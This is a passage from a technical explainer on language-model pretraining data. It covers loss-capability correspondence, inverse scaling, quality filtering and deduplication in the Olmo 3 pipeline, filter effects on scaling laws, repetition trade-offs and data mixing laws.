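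The result is strong evidence that data matters more than the other factors within this range, but several limits apply:

- The researchers' own models were small. The public models extend the range, but they differ in ways that the researchers did not control.
- The outcome was task loss, which is smoother than accuracy. Mamba never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of science questions, yet its loss there followed the power law.
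- Three main corpora are too few to tell which properties of a corpus move the curve, or by how much.
- The optimizer comparison covered reasonable settings only. Most runs with the plain Adam optimizer failed to converge, and the researchers excluded them.

However, some public models deviated from the curves of the researchers' models despite having the same architecture and data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that weight tying, which uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them, could be responsible, but they did not test this. They also argue that other architectures are unlikely to change the pattern much, but a comparison of existing designs cannot establish that.

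### Equal loss on one corpus and on two

On a fixed corpus, models with equal loss have similar capabilities. Lourie and colleagues (2026) call this the perplexity–capability correspondence, where perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

Lourie and colleagues tested the link between loss and capability on two transformer designs that apply normalization, a stabilizing step, at different points in each layer. One design was much harder to tune, but when they plotted accuracy on several tasks against pretraining loss, both designs followed the same trend. They used small models and tasks easy enough for such models to show progress, so the result supports the link but doesn't establish it for the abilities of very large models.

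A plausible explanation is that models trained on the same text learn many skills in a similar order, so the average loss indicates roughly how many of those skills a model has learned. Models trained on different corpora can have the same average loss but different strengths. One may predict news well and technical explanations badly, while another does the reverse.

Results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues illustrate this. The four models below have about 420 million parameters each and were trained on about 8 billion tokens each. The first row gives each model's average loss on held-out text from five corpora, and the other rows give its loss on the correct answers to four tasks. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense.

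| Loss on | Llama, FineWeb-Edu | Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | Llama, C4 | Mamba, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five held-out corpora | 3.58 | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| MMLU | 2.24 | 2.14 | 5.33 | 5.04 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.73 | 5.27 | 6.25 | 6.34 |
| HellaSwag | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.95 | 2.94 |
| PIQA | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.73 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's educational pages is far better at predicting the answers to MMLU's exam questions, while the one trained on C4 is slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes most of the figures much less than changing the training data does, though the match between architectures is only approximate, since the two FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.46 on ARC-Easy. The size of the MMLU gap also needs caution because MMLU loss can change a great deal over a small range of model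 sizes. A slightly smaller Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu had an MMLU loss of 3.52.

Training losses on different corpora cannot be compared directly, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. The usual solution is to test all the models on the same held-out text, but the choice of text affects the comparison. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted accuracy on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, against held-out loss for models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another broad collection. The RedPajama models appeared to improve sooner when the held-out text was C4, but the C4 models did when it was a collection of programming languages. The models' answers to the CoQA questions were the same in both plots. A likely reason for the reversal is that RedPajama contains much more code, which lowers its models'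 loss on programming languages without a matching gain on CoQA.

It is less clear how much a developer can alter a corpus before it counts as a different one. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) extended a fixed corpus by repeating it or by having a language model paraphrase its documents as questions, tables and other formats. They report that with both methods, benchmark performance improved as validation loss fell. Their models had at most 600 million parameters. The paraphrases came from documents already in the corpus, so the finding may not apply to adding text from new sources.

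Further training can weaken the correspondence between pretraining loss and capabilities, even when the corpus stays fixed. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models pretrained with different strengths of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. In three of the five groups, some models with similar pretraining loss performed differently on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that weight decay made little difference, but they tested models without fine-tuning. A developer who plans extensive post-training therefore needs to compare the models after that stage too.

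*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to forecast a language model's accuracy from its losses on individual tokens and its earlier task scores, instead of its average loss. This may capture differences that averaging would hide, but the network is harder to interpret than a fitted curve.

### From task loss to accuracy

On a multiple-choice question, a model is right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than every alternative. In the Chinchilla example, the probability of the correct answer rose from 24% to 29%. This increase switches the model from wrong to right if the most probable wrong answer has 26%, but leaves the score unchanged if that answer has 35%. The loss on the correct answer measures only that answer's probability, so it cannot determine accuracy by itself.

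Other scoring rules create steeper thresholds. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all ten must be right, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. At 50% per token, it gets the full answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% it does so 11% of the time, and at 90%, 35%. Going from 80% to 90% lowers the loss by only 0.12 nats per token but raises the score by 24 percentage points. A steady improvement can therefore look like an ability appearing suddenly. Some sudden gains remain when researchers change the metric, so thresholds cannot explain all of them.

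Simple forecasts of task performance from loss often fail. In a 2025 study, Lourie and colleagues reanalysed 46 tasks from earlier work by Gadre and colleagues, who had reported that performance follows a simple function of validation loss. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, fitted that function closely. On the other 28, performance worsened as loss fell, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising abruptly.

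The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and one way of testing them. When Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks with those from a second project, some patterns changed. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A task can therefore appear unpredictable because of how researchers measure it.

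Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They argue that errors accumulate when a forecast passes through an intermediate loss, and they predict accuracy directly from computation:

−ln Q = A / C^α

C is the training computation, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tasks, Q is accuracy rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect score. The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the results of runs that took up to 6.7 times as much computation as the runs used for the fit. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

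These findings are compatible with the 39% figure. Krajewski and colleagues studied 12 popular benchmarks, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. They avoided the range where scores on many tasks are flat or noisy, but developers with small models have to work in that range. The formula is most useful for extending a trend that has already begun on a fixed data mixture. It cannot be used to predict when scores on a task will first rise above chance, and its constants may not apply to another mixture.

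### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Performance on a task can also get predictably worse as loss falls. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which language models became worse as they grew. The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11 after testing on several families of models. The results concern models from 2023 and earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but two of the proposed explanations directly concern training data.

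The first is that larger models rely more on memorized text. In a task called Memo Trap, the model had to complete a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending. When the instruction was to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", larger models were more likely to choose "fonder". Predicting the usual ending lowers the loss during pretraining, where the saying nearly always appears in its standard form, but in this task it conflicts with the instruction.

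The second explanation is that models imitate mistakes in human writing. Larger models often rejected *modus tollens*, a valid form of argument: if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. People often get this wrong too, so the error may be common in the training text. The evidence is weak, however, because the correct answer to every question in the dataset was "Yes". A model that generally tended to answer "No" to such questions would score the same as one that had learned the error.

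McKenzie and colleagues attributed the decline on the other tasks to easier problems that resemble the intended one, or to misleading examples in the prompt. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) had already tested PaLM on the 11 tasks. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as the largest models in the contest. Performance continued to decline with scale on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on those four tasks.

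Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn to solve the easier, misleading problem and that larger ones learn to ignore it. They did not test this explanation, and on many of the tasks where performance recovered, the largest model was still no better than the smallest. GPT-4 later scored almost perfectly on the *modus tollens* task but remained below chance on Memo Trap. On another contest task, which required copying text without obeying instructions hidden in it, models first improved with size and then became worse, apparently because they had become better at following instructions of any kind.

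These reversals do not contradict the correspondence between loss and capability. Models with equal loss can behave alike even if a model with lower loss does worse. For example, two models trained on the same corpus could have equal loss and fail Memo Trap equally often.

### A procedure for comparing corpora

A developer comparing training corpora can combine these results as follows:

1. Choose tasks that represent the intended use. For each one, record the loss on the correct answers and the score that users care about. Use bits per byte if the models have different tokenizers.
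2. Set aside held-out text from every candidate corpus and from the target domain, and add at least one general collection that belongs to none of them. Keep all of it out of training, and use the same prompts and answer choices for every model.
3. Train models of several sizes on each corpus, with the same design and carefully tuned settings. Save checkpoints over a wide range of losses.
4. Plot task loss against each held-out loss separately, and fit the shifted power law. Leave the largest run out of the fit and check whether the curve predicts it.
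5. Plot accuracy as well, but extrapolate it only on tasks where the models are clearly above chance and the trend is regular.

The plots can then help to identify what a change has done:

| Observation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| New points lie further along the old curve | Training has become more effective, but a given loss still implies the same task performance |
| A new corpus gives a lower curve on every held-out set | At a given general loss, the new corpus teaches more of what the task needs |
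| The better corpus depends on the held-out set | The difference partly reflects how closely each corpus resembles the held-out text |
| The curve moves although the corpus is the same | The data, the tokenizer, weight tying or the test format may have changed unintentionally |
| Task loss falls but accuracy does not | The correct answers have become more probable without overtaking the wrong ones |

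A lower curve is not enough to justify choosing a corpus, because it does not show how much computation each point requires. Suppose that, for the same computation, corpus A gives a general loss of 3.0 and a task loss of 4.0, while corpus B gives 3.1 and 4.2. B's curve could still be lower if models trained on A had a task loss of 4.3 when their general loss was 3.1. But A is the better choice for this task and amount of computation. The developer should therefore compare task results at equal computation first, then use the curves to understand the difference and judge whether it is likely to persist in larger models.

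## Filtering data for quality

Many open training sets took most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and differ mainly in what their developers removed. Filtering can lower the loss a model reaches with a given amount of training, but it can also leave too little text for a long training run or remove material the model needs for another purpose.

Data quality here means how much a set of data improves a model's performance on a stated target per token. A page's quality therefore depends on the target and on the rest of the set. Most filters still score pages one at a time, because developers can score billions of pages but can't train a model on every combination of them.

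### From web archive to training set

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its open models, describes a recent pipeline step by step. The web portion started as 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl. Only 3.15 billion distinct documents, about 1.2%, reached the pretraining mix.

| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code and markup | 252.6 billion |
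| Rules and language filter | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | Near-identical copies | 9.8 billion |
| Substring deduplication | Repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and score | Mostly documents with low quality scores | 3.15 billion |

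Extraction separates the readable text from the code around it, and mistakes at this stage remain in the final corpus. An extractor that mangles equations removes mathematics even if it keeps every page. The Olmo team therefore took its mathematical web pages from FineMath, whose developers had reprocessed them to preserve the notation.

The rules act on surface features such as length, the share of alphabetic characters and internal repetition. They take little compute to run, and they removed 84.6% of the documents. They also involve judgments about content. For example, when the team prepared a separate collection of academic PDFs, it dropped documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. Such a rule removes badly scanned pages, but it would also remove a statistical yearbook.

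To remove exact duplicates, the team computed a short code from each document's text and kept one document per code. To remove near-copies, they used MinHash, which gives similar documents similar fingerprints, to group likely matches. They then measured the actual overlap within each group and kept the most recent version. Finally, they searched for long passages that recur across the corpus, such as standard page footers, and kept at least one copy of each. This last step removed 14% of the remaining text but hardly any whole documents.

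These counts measure how much each step removes, not how much it helps. For *Dolma*, an earlier corpus from the same institute, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on successive versions of the web data. Performance on HellaSwag improved as they added quality filters, then content filters, then paragraph deduplication, so the steps complemented each other, at least at that size.

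### What a classifier counts as good

After deduplication, the Olmo team trained a classifier to score the remaining documents. Developers give a classifier positive and negative examples, and it learns which words and phrases distinguish them. Its score for a new document estimates how much the document resembles the positive examples.

The examples used to train a quality classifier determine what counts as quality. As positive examples, the Olmo team used OpenHermes-2.5, which consists of instructions and answers; ELI5, in which Reddit users explain things in simple terms; and UltraChat and WildChat, which contain conversations with chatbots. The negative examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. A page therefore scores high if it reads like a helpful answer to a question. A clear explanation of how vaccines work would probably do well, while a poem or a transcript of a council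 meeting might do badly, even if it was well written.

The first two collections came from the recipe of DataComp-LM, a 2024 project on selecting training data. FineWeb-Edu, from the same year, instead selected pages for their educational value. Both standards are reasonable for a model that will mostly answer questions or take exams, but neither measures whether a page is true, original or useful to a historian.

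Filtering the whole corpus by score could remove most of the documents on a topic whose usual style differs from a chatbot's. The Olmo team limited this effect by comparing documents only with others on the same topic. It sorted the corpus into 24 topics and divided each into 20 tiers by score, which gave 480 groups. Within each topic, however, the classifier still gives higher scores to documents written in the style of the reference set.

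Using tiers also requires a better classifier. With a simple cut, the classifier only has to separate good documents from bad ones near the threshold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a developer who gives each tier a different weight needs the classifier to rank documents reliably across the whole range of quality.

### Rewriting pages instead of removing them

A page can contain useful information in a form that is hard to learn from. In midtraining, the Olmo team used text that language models had rewritten from existing pages. One such dataset, CraneMath, contains 5.6 billion tokens that Qwen3 rewrote from mathematical web pages. When the team continued training a partly trained model on a mix that included CraneMath, the model's score rose by 18.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 27.4 points on GSM8K.

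Those gains are measured against the same model before the extra training, so they combine the effect of rewriting with the effect of training on more mathematics. A test of rewritten web pages from another collection, Nemotron-CC, gives a better idea of what rewriting contributes. The team compared these pages with natural documents from the top 5% by quality score. Relative to the natural documents, pages rewritten as varied question-and-answer pairs raised scores by 1.5 points on tasks with short written answers and by 1.9 points on multiple-choice questions outside science, but gave no advantage on science questions. Four other formats, including lists of facts and condensed versions, did worse than the natural documents, and the team left them out.

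Rewriting can thus improve on filtering, but the gain depends on the format and was small when the alternative was already good text. Some of the gain may also come from training on text in the same format as the tests.

### Why quality belongs to a dataset and a target

Let V(S) be a model's score on some target after training on the dataset S. The value of adding a document x is then

V(S with x) − V(S)

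A classifier's score depends only on x, but this difference also depends on S and on the target. If a corpus contains ten thousand copies of an excellent page about photosynthesis, the classifier gives them all the same high score, even though the first copy may teach the model something and the later ones add little. Such duplication is common; 67% of the documents that passed the Olmo team's rules were exact duplicates.

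A clumsily written page may be valuable if it is one of the few that describe a rare disease or an obsolete programming language, but a score based on style cannot reflect that value. In the quantization model, another example of a skill is worth most just before a language model has enough examples to learn it.

Deduplication erases some information about quality, because people tend to copy good pages more often. *Olmo 3* cites evidence that the number of copies is a weak signal of a document's quality. The team accepted this loss so that it could choose which documents to repeat.

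The quality of a corpus also depends on what the developer wants the model to do. FineWeb-Edu was better than C4 for exam questions but slightly worse for everyday situations.

### How filters change the scaling law

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that filtering can change the slope of the scaling curve as well as its level, which suggests that it does more than remove useless tokens. They made 23 datasets from English Common Crawl text, 14 of them with filters. For the other nine, they used a language model to rewrite some or all of the documents as polished articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. The textbook format followed Microsoft's phi models, which drew attention to such data in 2023. Ardalani and colleagues trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted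 the standard scaling formula to the results for each dataset.

The table gives one sequence of filters, each applied to the output of the previous one. As before, A and α belong to the parameter penalty, and B and β to the data penalty.

| Dataset | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
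| Badly formatted pages removed | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Every step reduced B, which lowers the loss, and also reduced β, which makes the loss fall more slowly as data grow. With these constants, the data penalty of the final dataset is about half that of the starting collection at 10 billion tokens. At 10 trillion tokens it is only 17% smaller, and at around 100 trillion the starting collection's penalty becomes the smaller one. Rounding in the exponents alone could move that crossover point by more than a factor of ten. Removing offensive pages made the parameter curve much steeper but also raised it, and the next two filters partly reversed both changes.

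The same trade-off appeared throughout the study. Across the filtered datasets, the rank correlation was 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. Among the rewritten datasets, the exponents α and β tended to move in opposite directions (correlation −0.38), so data that gave a larger return on model size often gave a smaller return on additional tokens.

Part of this pattern could come from the fitting. Over a limited range of sizes, a high coefficient with a steep exponent can produce almost the same curve as a low coefficient with a shallow one, so measurement noise tends to move both together. Ardalani and colleagues also report that the standard fit gave a value of E below 0.1 in 59% of the combinations of training and test data, which is implausible because even an ideal model could not predict most text that well. A more stable fitting method gave the same general trends. This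 supports the conclusion that filters change the exponents, but the exact constants are much less certain.

The uncertainty matters most for the study's largest claims. Ardalani and colleagues estimate that exact deduplication, which reduced the data to 83% of its original volume, cut the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. They estimate that a stricter form of deduplication needed 10 times less computation than exact deduplication and 300 times less than no deduplication, although multiplying the factors of 100 and 10 would give 1,000. All of these estimates come from extrapolated curves, so they are good evidence that removing duplicates helps but don't reliably show how much computation it saves.

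The curves often crossed, which is the more useful result for a developer. A dataset that gave the lowest loss for small models could do worse than others at larger sizes, and the best choice also depended on whether parameters, data or computation was the limit. No run repeated a document, so repetition cannot explain these crossings. The study projected that, at the scale of the largest current training runs, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would differ by up to 182 times between datasets. Even if that figure is far too high, a developer who changes the filter cannot assume that 20 tokens per parameter is still the right ratio.

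Ardalani and colleagues also checked whether word frequencies could explain the exponents, as a simple reading of the quantization model might suggest. The steepness of the token distribution was almost uncorrelated with β and weakly negatively correlated with α (−0.37). This rules out predicting a filter's effect by counting words, but it does not refute the quantization model, which concerns the frequencies of skills rather than of tokens.

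According to Ardalani and colleagues, Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that pruning, which discards the less useful training examples, can beat a power law and approach exponential improvement. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.37, halving the data penalty takes 6.5 times as much data. With exponential improvement, each halving would take the same additional amount of data. The newer study fitted a power law to every dataset, so it cannot show whether any practical text filter achieves exponential improvement.

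### A scaling law with a quality term

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added quality to the formula directly:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

The data quality Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data get worse. The exponent γ sets how strongly quality affects the loss. To measure γ, the researchers corrupted between 0% and 50% of the documents in samples of C4 by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. Q was the share of documents left intact. They trained small models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, with three runs for every combination of size and quality.

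For language modelling, one of their fits gave B = 1,441.5, β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. Because B/(D^β × Q^γ) equals B/(D × Q^(γ/β))^β, a dataset of quality Q is worth as much as

D × Q^(γ/β)

clean tokens. Here γ/β is about 1.01, so the effective amount of data is almost exactly proportional to the share of clean documents. Subramanyam and colleagues describe the models as robust because γ is below 1, which is true of the loss. In terms of data, though, a corrupted document was worth approximately nothing.

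The fitted law can be used to compare three ways of training on web text when half the documents are corrupted.

| Training data | Data penalty, nats |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens, half the documents corrupted | 0.209 |
| The 5 billion tokens in the clean documents | 0.208 |
| 10 billion tokens, all clean | 0.158 |

If half of a training set is corrupted, deleting that half barely changes the loss but halves the computation. The loss improves only if the developer replaces the deleted documents with new clean ones. Filtering therefore helps most when good text is plentiful compared with the training budget.

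In a parallel experiment on English-to-German translation, γ/β was about 0.69, and a dataset with half its examples corrupted was worth about 62% as much as a clean one. This corruption blanked out tokens without inserting false ones, so the remaining words could still help. The value of Q therefore depends on the kind of damage, and a developer would need to re-estimate it for advertising, machine-translated text or factual errors.

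In this law, quality changes the height of the data curve but not its exponent, whereas Ardalani and colleagues found that both change. The results may differ because the experiments varied quality in different ways. Random corruption affects every kind of text equally, so it leaves the training distribution largely unchanged. Real filters remove some subjects and styles more than others, which changes the mix of skills in the data as well as the amount of usable text. Subramanyam and colleagues also used only one model size for each task, so they could not test whether quality affects how much a model gains from additional parameters.

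### Why a longer training run needs a looser filter

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with a large training budget must repeat it. Text loses value as it is repeated, and at some point new text of lower quality becomes more useful than another pass over the best text.

Whether filtering helps can depend on how long a model trains. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs to train CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. One popular filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose captions best fit their images. When training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats, this filter improved average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points over no filtering. Beyond 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better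 results.

They modelled the change by giving each part of the pool its own exponent b. If the number of samples seen grows from n₁ to n₂, the part of the error that training can remove is multiplied by (n₂/n₁)^b. The exponent was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth tenth. Repetition weakens it, so that on pass k it is

b_k = b × (1/2)^((k−1)/τ)

where τ is the number of passes after which the exponent has halved.

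Suppose two pools of equal size have exponents of −0.18 and −0.10, and both have a τ of 4. Under Goyal and colleagues' rule for mixtures, the combined pool starts with the average exponent, −0.14, and has a τ of 8. The model has already seen one pool's worth of other data when training begins, and the table sets its removable error at that point to 1.

| Further training, in pools' worth of samples | Error, best pool only | Error, both pools |
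|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.830 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 0.781 | 0.803 |
| 8 | 0.749 | 0.751 |
| 16 | 0.735 | 0.710 |

The strict filter gives lower error in short runs, the two filters are nearly equal after eight passes over the best pool, and the looser filter gives lower error in long runs. By the fifth pass, the exponent of the best pool has weakened to −0.090, so fresh data from the second pool would reduce the error more than another pass over the best pool. The mixed run takes longer to catch up because half of its early training, when the error falls fastest, is on the weaker data.

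Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern. According to their fitted curves, the top 10% of the data was best for up to 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. They estimated these curves from separate pools of data, then confirmed them by training on combinations of the pools. The exact thresholds may not apply to text, because CLIP learns by comparing image-text pairs with one another, and developers commonly repeat its data 30 to 40 times.

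The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar shift for language models. The model's developers divided an English web corpus into 20 quality tiers and kept only the top few, repeating them as needed to fill a fixed token budget. Keeping the top three tiers, or 15% of the tokens, worked best at the smallest scale tested, while keeping the top six, or 30%, worked best at the largest scales.

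A developer can estimate before training how many times the model will repeat the filtered text by dividing the token budget by the number of tokens left after filtering. The Olmo team had 8.14 trillion tokens of web text and used 4.51 trillion in training. Keeping only the top 5% by quality would have required about 11 passes over the data, while keeping the top 25% would have required 2.2.

The team could also vary the number of repetitions by tier, whereas a single cut-off treats every surviving document alike. In its experiments, it selected 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. Repeating the top 5% several times and filling the rest of the budget with single copies of the next-best documents gave better results than taking the top quarter once. For the final mix, the team set a separate repetition curve for each topic and allowed at most seven copies of any tier, a limit it had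 found by experiment.

### What a filter does to dialects and rare topics

Filters usually remove some kinds of text at higher rates than others. A language classifier trained mostly on standard English may reject some dialects as foreign or unclear. A classifier whose positive examples are chatbot answers may give oral history low scores, and filtering by a list of offensive words can remove medical pages or pages where people discuss slurs used against them. One of Ardalani and colleagues' filters for badly formatted text rejected pages with inline code, including any that contained a curly bracket, which would exclude many programming tutorials.

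Suppose a pool of one billion documents includes 100,000 in a particular dialect. If a filter keeps 10% of all documents but only 1% of those in the dialect, 1,000 dialect documents remain. The dialect's share of the data has fallen by a factor of 10, and its number of documents by a factor of 100. The model may then have too few examples to learn skills that depend on them, such as understanding the dialect's verb forms.

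As with any rare skill, the average loss would barely change if a model became worse at the dialect. If the loss on the dialect rose by a full nat, the average would rise by about 0.0001 nats on an unfiltered test set, and by only 0.00001 on one that the developer had passed through the same filter. The average might even fall on the filtered set, because a more uniform test set is easier to predict. Standard benchmarks are also unlikely to reveal the decline. The main results for Olmo 3, for example, cover mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and reading comprehension, so a model could lose much of its ability to understand a dialect without a visible change in its scores.

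Ardalani and colleagues evaluated their models on domains that included patents, film subtitles, medical abstracts and emails. For each domain, they ranked the 14 filtered datasets by each constant of the scaling law. The rankings for different domains agreed only moderately, with average correlations between 0.32 and 0.46, so a filter chosen for its effect on one domain may be a poor choice for another.

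Filters based on popularity can also be biased against recent pages. Ardalani and colleagues sorted pages by PageRank, a measure of how many other pages link to them and how prominent those pages are. High-ranking pages gave better results than low-ranking ones, but keeping only the high-ranking pages did not beat the unfiltered baseline. Pages missing from the ranking did better, probably because many were too recent to appear in it. A strict popularity filter would have removed these pages and any information they contained about new events and technologies.

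A developer can detect such losses by setting aside test documents before filtering, labeling them by dialect, topic and date, and measuring what share of each group survives each step. The measurement takes very little compute compared with training a model. If a group's survival rate is far below the average, the developer can find the step responsible and relax it for that group before training begins.

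## Choosing the proportions of different sources

After filtering, a developer usually has several pools of text, such as web pages, code, books and scientific papers, and must decide what share of the training tokens to draw from each. These shares, called mixture weights, add up to one, so a larger share for code means a smaller share for something else. According to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), early developers set the weights by experiment and intuition. Researchers have since developed mixing laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its mixture weights. These laws predict losses well near the scale of the runs used to fit them, but it is less certain that using them gives better weights than an equal split.

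### Choosing a target

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the mixture weights, and let L₁(h), L₂(h) and so on be the losses that a model trained with those weights has on held-out text from each domain, or kind of text. The developer looks for the weights that minimize

w₁L₁(h) + w₂L₂(h) + …

The numbers w₁, w₂ and so on represent how much each domain matters for the intended use. A mixing law can't supply them, so the designer has to choose them. The designer of a programming assistant might assign most of the importance to code. A developer who doesn't want to neglect any domain could instead minimize the loss on the worst domain. DoReMi, an early automatic method, does roughly this by giving more weight to domains on which the model is furthest behind a reference model.

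Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, compared two targets for choosing the weights of the seven domains in SlimPajama, a text collection. One was the average loss over those domains, and the other was the loss on the instructions and answers in OpenHermes, which was not part of the training data. They calculated the best weights for each target and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens with each set. For comparison, they trained two more models, one with equal weights and one with SlimPajama's default proportions, which follow the size of each domain. The table gives percentage scores, and CORE is the median over a broad set of tasks.

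| Training weights | CORE | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the average domain | 56 | 32 | 60 | 40 | 72 |
| Best for OpenHermes | 58 | 37 | 67 | 40 | 72 |
| Equal | 53 | 30 | 46 | 40 | 70 |
| Default | 52 | 25 | 51 | 43 | 71 |

Each optimized model had the lowest loss on its own target. The choice of target changed the MMLU score by five points but did not affect the HellaSwag score. Each row represents only one model, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Part of OpenHermes's advantage may come from sharing the tests' format, as with rewritten web pages.

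### Two mixing laws

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed an exponential formula for the loss on domain i, with the model size and the amount of training held fixed:

L_i(h) = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 h₁ + t_i2 h₂ + …)

The constant c_i is the loss that no change in the mixture can remove, and k_i sets the size of the rest. Each t describes how one training domain affects the loss on domain i, and a negative value means the training domain lowers that loss. Ye and colleagues rejected a power law because it would give an infinite loss for a domain with zero weight, but real models have a moderate loss even on kinds of text they have never seen.

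To choose between candidate formulas, the researchers trained models on 32 mixtures of GitHub code, web pages and books. They fitted each formula to 24 of the mixtures and used it to predict the loss on the other eight. The exponential law's average error was 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. Always guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105. In a separate fit to five broad domains, most of the t values linking different domains were close to zero, so the loss on a domain depended mainly on how much of that domain was in the training data. But dialogue helped with internet text, and code and mathematics made prose harder to predict.

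Fitting the law directly at full scale would require many full-sized training runs. Ye and colleagues avoid this in three steps:

1. Train small models of several sizes on a range of mixtures, and use a power law in training steps to predict their losses after longer training.
2. For each mixture, use a power law in model size to predict the loss of the large model.
3. Fit the mixing law to these predicted losses and calculate the weights that minimize the target.

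A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens using mixture weights chosen with this procedure, performed about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture. The procedure requires two extrapolations before the mixing law is fitted, and errors in either carry over into the final mixture weights.

Shukor and colleagues include model size and data in the law itself. Their additive law is

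L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where the developer fits a separate set of constants for each target. Because the mixture has its own term, the best weights are the same for every model size and amount of data. In their joint law, A and B also depend on the weights, so the best mixture can change with scale.

Suppose there are two sources, with the invented constants C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1 and γ = 0.5 for both. The mixture term in the loss is then 1/(2√h₁ + √h₂).

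| Weight of source 1 | Weight of source 2 | Loss due to the mixture, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.471 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.450 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.447 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.452 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.500 |

The best split is 80% to 20%, but shifting it by ten percentage points in either direction raises the loss by at most 0.005 nats. Removing the weaker source raises it by 0.053 nats. If real mixtures behave like this, developers only need to get the weights roughly right, but they should be wary of setting any to zero.

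To fit their laws, Shukor and colleagues trained models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using up to 60 mixtures with evenly spaced weights for each size. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on new mixtures. The additive law's average error ranged from 0.31% on C4 to 4.45% on Wikipedia. The joint law reduced the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but raised the GitHub error from 1.17% to 2.51%.

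Even these small percentage errors can exceed differences in loss that matter. An error of 2% on a loss of 2 nats is 0.04 nats, more than the 0.034 nats that Chinchilla was predicted to gain from four times the computation. The errors are less damaging than their size suggests, because an error that affects all mixtures equally does not change which one looks best.

The fitting runs took about four times as much computation in total as the 7-billion-parameter run they were meant to inform. Shukor and colleagues later found that about 10 mixtures were enough for three or four domains and about 20 for six or eight, so a developer could use much less computation. Their laws assume an unlimited supply of new text from every source, so they may give a small source a weight it can reach only if its text is repeated.

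### How sources compete for capacity

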